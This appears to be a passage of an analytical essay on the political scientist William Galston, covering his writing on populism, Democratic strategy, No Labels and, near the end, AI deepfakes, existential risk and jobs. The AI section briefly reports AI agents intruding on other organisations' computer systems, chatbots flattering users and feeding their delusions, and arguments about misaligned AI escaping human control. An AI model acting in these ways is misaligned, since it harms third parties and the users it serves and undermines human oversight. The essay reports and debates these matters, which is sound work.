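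Readers have disagreed about which cause he considers more important. Democracy Digest's *The right way to defend democracy* reports that Barton Swaim's review in the *Journal* credited him with an excellent case that economic stagnation lay behind the populist surge of 2016. Shikha Dalmia, editor of the online magazine The UnPopulist, took one of his theses to be that the anxiety was social, not material. Galston names both causes but does not say how much each contributed. That matters for his remedies, because higher wages would do little for people whose main complaint is that others look down on them.

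He concluded from the evidence on public opinion that there was reason for concern but not panic. In a 2017 survey of European and North American countries, median support for representative democracy was 80 per cent, while 13 per cent favoured a leader whom neither legislature nor courts could restrain. In an American survey from a project he took part in, 23 per cent were open to a strong leader who did not have to bother with Congress and elections. That was worrying, but support for such a leader was no higher than two decades earlier. But he rejected the claim that populism had peaked when Emmanuel Macron won in France in 2017. In *Anti-Pluralism* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk about the book, he listed later populist gains in Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic and Italy.

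His first remedy is to separate threats to the system from disputes about policy. He thinks independent courts, a free press and the rule of law must be defended no matter what. But a government that raises tariffs, leaves an international body or admits fewer immigrants has not abandoned liberal democracy, and Galston thinks treating such policies as illegitimate does more harm than arguing about them. He considers immigration the issue that has done the most to spark populism. He wants a compromise on it and says that calling worried citizens bigots won't settle the dispute.

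Galston wants economic growth that reaches every class and region. His model is the late 1990s, when full employment gave workers bargaining power and incomes rose at about the same rate at every level. He wants government to step in where markets do not raise wages. He would also use transport and broadband to connect small towns with the cities where growth is concentrated. The book includes bolder ideas too, such as worker ownership of firms and a sovereign wealth fund.

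### What the reviewers objected to

Gilad Edelman, in the Washington Monthly, thought some of these proposals surprisingly left-wing but found the politics naive. Galston blamed partisanship and gridlock for the country's failure to deal with inequality, but Edelman replied that inequality was one of the things the parties were fighting about. He argued that Republicans had moved far to the right, had spent decades stirring up resentment of immigrants and minorities, and did not regard Trump's populism as a problem to solve. He also thought Galston too willing to take hostility to immigrants in good faith, when some of it rested on false beliefs that no change in policy would correct.

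The objection about gridlock is strong, because a bipartisan remedy needs two willing parties. Galston later moved partway toward it. By 2023 he was saying that there was a "profound asymmetry" between the parties and that only the Republicans under Trump threatened constitutional institutions. He still supported compromise but no longer treated the two parties as equally responsible.

A review in the conservative National Review, *The Center-Left Reckons with Globalization’s Consequences* (2018), was more favourable. The reviewer noted that Galston treats elitism as a second "deformation" of liberal democracy, in which officials shelter from the public in courts, bureaucracies and international bodies, and mistake their class interests for the public good. The reviewer added that some of populism's opponents share its habits, as when Hillary Clinton called some of Trump's supporters "irredeemable".

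This makes it hard to accuse Galston of ignoring the failures of the political centre, though he is gentler about some than others. In the lecture he attributes the decline of manufacturing to foreign competition and does not discuss the trade agreements that encouraged it, including the North American one he had supported in the White House. He was blunter in The UnPopulist's *Taking the Dark Passions Driving Our Wave of Populist Authoritarianism Seriously*, a 2025 conversation with Dalmia and Matthew Kuchem. He says there that the United States lost 5.3 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2010, almost a third of the total, and that he does not recall politicians making much of it. He adds that governing elites had assumed that if globalisation was good for the country, it must be good for everybody.

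Other critics attacked the definition. *The Populist Specter*, a review in Bunk, complained that Galston neither defines populism convincingly nor gives it a history, and uses the word mainly as an insult. The complaint about his definition is unfair, since he says exactly which principles populists accept and which they reject, but the one about history is better founded. Edelman also noticed that the book leaves out America's progressive populists, the farmers and workers who organised against railways and banks. Many of them attacked an economic elite without wanting to weaken the courts or the press, which is a difficulty for Galston's claim that populism is anti-pluralist. If he says they were not populists, the claim becomes true by definition.

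### Swing voters and the break with No Labels

Galston and Kamarck applied the same view of culture to Democratic strategy in *The New Politics of Evasion* (2022). As in 1989, they accused the party of believing three myths: that "people of color" think and vote alike, that economics always matters more than culture, and that a progressive majority is emerging.

Much of Galston and Kamarck's advice was unchanged. They still told Democrats to win over voters in the middle instead of waiting for a hidden majority, and they still doubted that an economic message could make up for distrust on cultural questions. But the party's situation had changed. In 1989 it had been losing presidential elections badly, while by 2022 it had won the popular vote in seven of the last eight but could still lose the presidency through a few closely divided states. Galston and Kamarck, who had asked in the earlier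 paper how many more black voters the party could bring to the polls, now warned that Hispanic voters in particular might not stay with it. They also thought losing had become more dangerous, because a second Trump presidency would endanger democracy.

Trump won in 2024 and gained among Hispanic voters, which fits the warning. But inflation and President Joe Biden's age also hurt the Democrats, so the result does not show that a more moderate message would have won.

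Galston ended his connection with No Labels because of the same concern about Trump. By spring 2023 the group had a $70 million plan to get on the ballot in all fifty states for a possible bipartisan ticket. It called this an insurance policy in case both parties chose unacceptable candidates. Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator who supported the plan, suggested that the group might instead endorse whichever major candidate accepted its platform.

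Galston argued against the plan inside the organisation and left publicly when he saw that he would not succeed. In a statement in a news report that the Election Law Blog reposted, he praised the group's record on bipartisan legislation. He said he left because Biden was not the equivalent of a former president who threatened the constitutional order, and because any split in the anti-Trump vote could put Trump back in office.

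On a podcast that April, Galston explained why a centrist ticket would not draw equally from both sides (Bennett and Galston, 2023, *No Labels ‘Would Serve as a Spoiler Benefiting the Republican Ticket’*). About 75 per cent of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only about half of Democrats called themselves liberal, so the Democrats had more moderates to lose. No Labels gave up the plan on 4 April 2024, so voters never tested his prediction. Talcott (2024), in *No Labels announces it won’t run a third party presidential ticket*, quotes its co-founder Nancy Jacobson as saying that no candidate with a credible path to victory had emerged.

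### The dark passions

In *Anti-Pluralism*, Galston looked mainly for policies that would answer populist grievances. In the short book *Anger, Fear, Domination*, Galston (2025) turned to the emotions behind those grievances and the speakers who use those emotions. He focuses on five "dark passions": anger, humiliation, resentment, fear and the drive to dominate others. He also discusses hatred, which he distinguishes from anger because it is directed at what someone is rather than what they have done.

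Galston thinks these passions are a permanent part of human nature, though which is strongest depends on circumstances. He gives most attention to humiliation. People who believe that the powerful despise or ignore them become resentful, and resentment leads to a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms them too. He attributes Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine partly to humiliation. As an intelligence officer in East Germany, Putin watched Soviet power collapse and found that people no longer feared him. Galston doubts that a cost-benefit calculation could explain such a damaging war.

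Dalmia objected that humiliation made sense in China or India but not in the West, which had been winning for a century. Galston answered that a country can win while many of its people lose. American industrial workers had once held a respected place in society but then found that neither party paid them much attention.

Speech turns such private feelings into a political force. Someone with a grievance hears a speaker describe it and learns from the crowd's response that others feel the same. The speaker then offers to act for all of them. People who felt weak alone now feel powerful, and the speaker can direct that power against an enemy. Galston's main modern example is Trump, who told a conservative conference in 2023, "I am your retribution." Galston was horrified when he first watched a Trump rally, but he soon decided he was seeing "democratic politics in its purest form". He meant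 that persuasion is the core of politics, and that Trump had persuaded a party committed to free trade and limited government to change its mind.

Galston believes liberals failed to see the danger because they held several comforting illusions. They thought liberal democracy was natural and easy to establish, as American leaders did when they invaded Iraq. They assumed that economic issues were the real ones and cultural issues a distraction, and that national loyalty was out of date. They were naive about people's capacity for evil and believed that history was moving in their direction. As a result, they let their policies "speak for themselves" and neglected persuasion.

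His remedy is speech that calms the passions. He cites Franklin Roosevelt's first inaugural address in 1933 and Robert Kennedy's speech in Indianapolis on the night of Martin Luther King's murder in 1968. Kennedy broke the news to a mostly black audience and urged them not to give way to anger, and the city escaped the riots that broke out elsewhere. Neither case proves that the speech itself calmed people. Roosevelt also reformed the banks and spent heavily, and many things besides Kennedy's words could have kept Indianapolis quiet.

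In a question sent online before the launch, someone asked how to reverse the spread of angry rhetoric. Galston answered that fighting fire with fire often makes a bigger fire. But he does not ask Democrats to be passive. If Republicans redraw electoral districts in mid-decade to gain seats, he thinks Democratic governors may do the same, provided they say they dislike it and promise a national law against it.

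### How readers received the book

Jonathan Rauch, Galston's colleague at Brookings, called the book a "masterpiece" in The UnPopulist's *Why Is the American Experiment in Trouble?*. He disclosed that he was Galston's friend and had made suggestions on the manuscript.

Peter Berkowitz, a conservative scholar at the Hoover Institution, admired Galston's analysis but not all his examples. In *Dark Passions, Democratic Politics, and the Liberal Spirit* (RealClearWire, 2025), he complained that Galston condemns the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 but does not mention the riots of the previous summer. Galston also blames Trump for teaching voters to trust leaders without virtue but says nothing about Bill Clinton, whom Galston had served. Some of Berkowitz's comparisons are strained, but his general point is sound. If everyone has dark passions, examples from Galston's own side would have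 made his case more convincing.

The Australian political scientist James Walter (2025), in *Dark passions and inflammatory speech*, asked instead why so many people who were far from disadvantaged, including billionaires, had also supported Trump. He thought Galston had not considered how radically the market economy might need to be corrected. At the launch, a retired banker had asked a similar question about Trump's support. Galston replied that wealthy supporters were acting largely from self-interest, since Trump promised them tax advantages, and that they were at most a fifth of the population. He said the core of the coalition was still the people who felt ignored. His reply is plausible, but it makes the dark passions only part of the explanation for Trump's victories, and it does not answer Walter's point about inequality.

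Galston now places his hopes in leadership. He told Dalmia and Kuchem that he saw a "rising appetite for a peacemaker" among voters in the political centre, though he admitted that he could not prove such a leader would succeed. He had also lost some confidence in civic education, which he had worked on for years at Maryland, because he now thought the problem was political and needed a political solution. Galston and Chavez (2026) still address the subject in *Toward A New Birth of Patriotism*, citing a poll in which only 37 per cent of the youngest adults said they were proud to be American. They call for improving young people's lives and teaching them to value American democracy.

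Galston had argued in *Liberal Purposes* that liberalism has its own idea of the good and needs certain virtues. In December 2026, Rauch (2026) asked him in *Demagogues Exploit Democracy's Dark Passions* whether that case was now more necessary than ever. Galston thought it was. He recalled writing the book when most people took liberalism for granted and the only question seemed to be when it would reach the rest of the world.

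## Public statements on artificial intelligence, 2020–2026

Galston came to artificial intelligence late and has written little about it. His main statements are a 2020 Brookings paper, two 2025 columns in *The Wall Street Journal*, and a September 2026 podcast. He is mostly interested in how AI will affect elections, work and voters. On technical questions he relies on experts, who disagree with one another.

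### Deepfakes and the 2020 election

In the January 2020 Brookings paper *Is seeing still believing*, Galston discussed deepfakes, AI-made video or audio in which real people appear to say or do things they never did. He thought they might become undetectable in time for that year's presidential election. Israeli researchers had just released a method for putting one person's face on another's that saved hours or even days of work. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, estimated that a hundred people were working on making synthetic video for every one working on detecting it.

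Galston feared that a forgery released late in a campaign could change the result. Even a reliable test would take longer than making the fake, so the false version might lead the news for days or weeks. He worried as much about candidates who would dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. In 2012, someone recorded Mitt Romney telling donors that 47 per cent of Americans were happy to depend on the government, and nobody disputed that the recording was real. Galston warned that from 2020 on, a campaign could plausibly claim that a computer had made such a recording, and that voters without evidence they could trust would then believe only their own side.

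He also cited cases from abroad. A Belgian political party made a video in which a fake Donald Trump boasted of leaving the Paris climate agreement and told Belgians to do the same. The uproar ended only when the party's media team admitted the forgery. In Gabon, a suspected deepfake may have contributed to an attempted coup.

Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) place such worries in a longer history in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, where they discuss earlier changes in audio and video technology and the uses of fakery over the centuries. That history is somewhat reassuring, because people had to decide which photographs to trust long before deepfakes, and they could ask who had published them. But it does not answer Galston's point about denial, because Republicans who distrusted *Mother Jones*, the left-wing magazine that published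 the Romney recording, could still hear the candidate's own voice.

Galston drew on the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for his discussion of legal remedies. A complete ban on deepfakes would probably violate the Constitution, and copyright and defamation law would rarely help. A 2019 House bill would have made it a crime to distribute a deepfake without a digital marker and a written notice. Critics objected that its broad wording also covered satire, and that honest people would label their work while those trying to swing an election would not. Galston did not expect the bill to pass.

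Galston was more hopeful about changing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Chesney and Citron wanted to protect only companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services. Even that would have done little to curb deception in elections, since much political deception is lawful.

None of this could be ready by November, so Galston proposed a stopgap. A nonpartisan "SWAT team" of academic and industry researchers would run a hotline day and night, and would rule within 24 hours on suspected deepfakes sent in by candidates. News organisations and internet platforms would pledge in advance to label whatever the team judged false, and the platforms would also remove it. Galston said the plan would work only if both parties and their candidates accepted it. He warned the platforms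 that if they did nothing and deepfakes spread through the election, Congress might take away their legal immunity. He also criticised Facebook for leaving up a crudely altered video of the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. The paper disclosed that Facebook was a Brookings donor.

The proposal needed no new law, and a trusted team could have vouched for real recordings as well as exposed false ones. But it depended on being able to detect fakes. Alex Engler's *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails*, a Brookings paper in the same series, predicted that automated detection would probably become impossible fairly soon. Galston cited the paper in a footnote and quoted a computer scientist who expected the same, yet he suggested making the team permanent if it worked in 2020. Without a reliable test, the team's rulings would have rested on its reputation, which is hard to keep in a polarised country.

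States have since favoured a remedy much like the one Galston doubted. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) counted more than two dozen states with laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Most of these laws only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that lawmakers would always be "addressing yesterday's problems".

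### The column on AI "doomsayers"

By 2025 Galston was writing about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *AI Doomsayer* (Galston, 2025), a column the *Journal* ran on 26 August as "Should We Believe the AI Doomsayers?", he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

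Yudkowsky thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that could match or surpass human intelligence, could develop goals at odds with those of its creators, a problem known as misalignment. It might also improve its own abilities faster than people could learn to control it. Humanity might therefore get only one chance to build it correctly, and Yudkowsky wanted officials to slow down, rethink and regulate. He and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

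Galston accepted that AI was dangerous but found this alarm "excessive". He complained that Yudkowsky wrote as though nobody else were thinking about the problem, when Google researchers had recently published a long assessment proposing defences against misalignment. He pointed out that experts disagreed. The AI Futures Project had explored scenarios in which superhuman AI controlled or exterminated people, while "AI as Normal Technology", by computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI would stay manageable for the foreseeable future. He also doubted that AGI was within reach or that progress was speeding up.

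The point about Google is weaker than it looks, because its paper shows that others share Yudkowsky's worry about misalignment but not that the defences will work. A company that plans such defences presumably thinks it may need them. Yudkowsky's schooling has no bearing on whether he is right. Soares made his and Yudkowsky's case on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, arguing that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes and that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it. The host, Jon Bateman, noted that heads of AI companies and respected independent experts also acknowledge an existential threat.

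Galston's better argument is that experts disagree, because their disagreement counts against certainty on either side. It doesn't justify ignoring the danger, though, and he did not claim that it did.

His doubt about the pace of progress was common that summer. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), published six weeks earlier, also cited evidence that improvement had slowed, and concluded that more urgent harms should come first. That doubt now looks mistaken. McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites two studies that found the abilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024, and that the rate was increasing.

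Galston gave more weight to harms that were already visible. AI could disrupt office work, and a chatbot used as a therapist might fail to recognise suicidal thoughts or feed a user's delusions of grandeur. He argued that these psychological harms come from AI that is too closely aligned with its users, since it offers support when they need a warning. His point about flattery is perceptive, but it is hard to reconcile with his own definition of misalignment. A company selling a chatbot does not intend it to encourage delusions, so a chatbot that does so is at odds with its creators' goals.

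Galston ended by asking businesses, officials and technology experts to find a path "between complacency and panic". This describes an attitude more than a policy and leaves open what a government should do when companies and experts disagree.

### Office jobs and political upheaval

In *AI and White-Collar Politics*, a *Journal* column of 4 November 2025, Galston wrote that AI's disruption of desk jobs would affect politics, as the loss of factory jobs had in the 2000s. He thought this might be the fastest economic transformation in American history. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had together made $360 billion in capital investments over the previous year, much of it for AI and data centres, and their spending was accelerating.

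For comparison, he noted that agriculture's share of American workers fell from about half when industrial capitalism took off in the late nineteenth century to about 1.6 per cent by 2023. Manufacturing's share fell from about a third in the 1950s to about 8 per cent in 2025. He attributed much of both declines to technology.

These figures show that technology can shrink a whole category of work, but both declines took generations. The prediction of an upheaval therefore depends on AI replacing jobs quickly. Galston's evidence that it will is mainly investment, which shows what companies expect AI to do, not how many jobs it will replace.

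Riley, another *Journal* columnist, has used the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu to argue that AI will have a smaller effect. Acemoglu thinks models can learn what people train them to learn, but that real jobs also involve tacit knowledge and judgment about how to apply it to a particular problem. This is a reason to expect AI to take over some tasks before whole occupations. AI could still affect politics, because people may resent losing status or prospects while they still have a job.

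Other writers expect a larger shock than Galston described. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on Substack, argues that the real political backlash has not started yet. It cites a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

### The podcast and the debate of September 2026

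The argument about existential risk moved into national politics in September 2026. Over the preceding months, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. Amodei and other industry leaders then called for a more moderate pace of development. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported for NPR on a week of surging fears. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", but he allowed that the government could set some guardrails. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five polls from that year in which between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

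Galston appeared on the Brookings podcast TechTank around 21 September. In the episode, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026), Darrell West questioned him and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, about current proposals for AI safety. Brookings' summary of the episode attributes no position to either guest.

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) wanted to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In October, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the President's accord let those companies define the scope of their own oversight. Galston's appearance beside Wheeler is not evidence that Galston shares these views. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), which collects views from scholars across the institution,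 is not evidence of this either.

Galston's position on record about how real the danger is comes from his August 2025 column. He wrote it a year before the intrusions and before Amodei asked for a slower pace, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

On regulation, Galston's appeal for business, government and experts to work together leaves open the hardest choice, which is between the two bipartisan coalitions that Daniel Castro describes in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might combine to curb large technology companies and constrain the pace of AI. Democrats and Republicans whom Castro calls "pragmatic" might instead combine to speed up its adoption and strengthen American leadership. That label shows which coalition Castro prefers, but his distinction is still useful.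 Galston's own forecasts about Congress and AI date from 2020 and concern only deepfakes.

In his November 2025 column, Galston expected AI to affect voters. The polls Hendrix compared show widespread unease about AI, although Republicans are less worried than Democrats.

| Poll (2026) | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
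| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Question wording probably explains much of the range. CBS and Quinnipiac both asked in the second half of September whether companies should slow down or stop, but Quinnipiac mentioned evaluating safety and got a result 22 points higher. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for Semafor on another September poll, in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. A majority already held that view in Fox's January poll, so the concern predates September's warnings.

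None of these questions was about whether AI would decide people's votes. Democrats used Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign, which suggests they thought AI might decide some votes. McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but he concedes that it played no part in 2024 and did not appear in Gallup's latest list of the problems that matter most to Americans.
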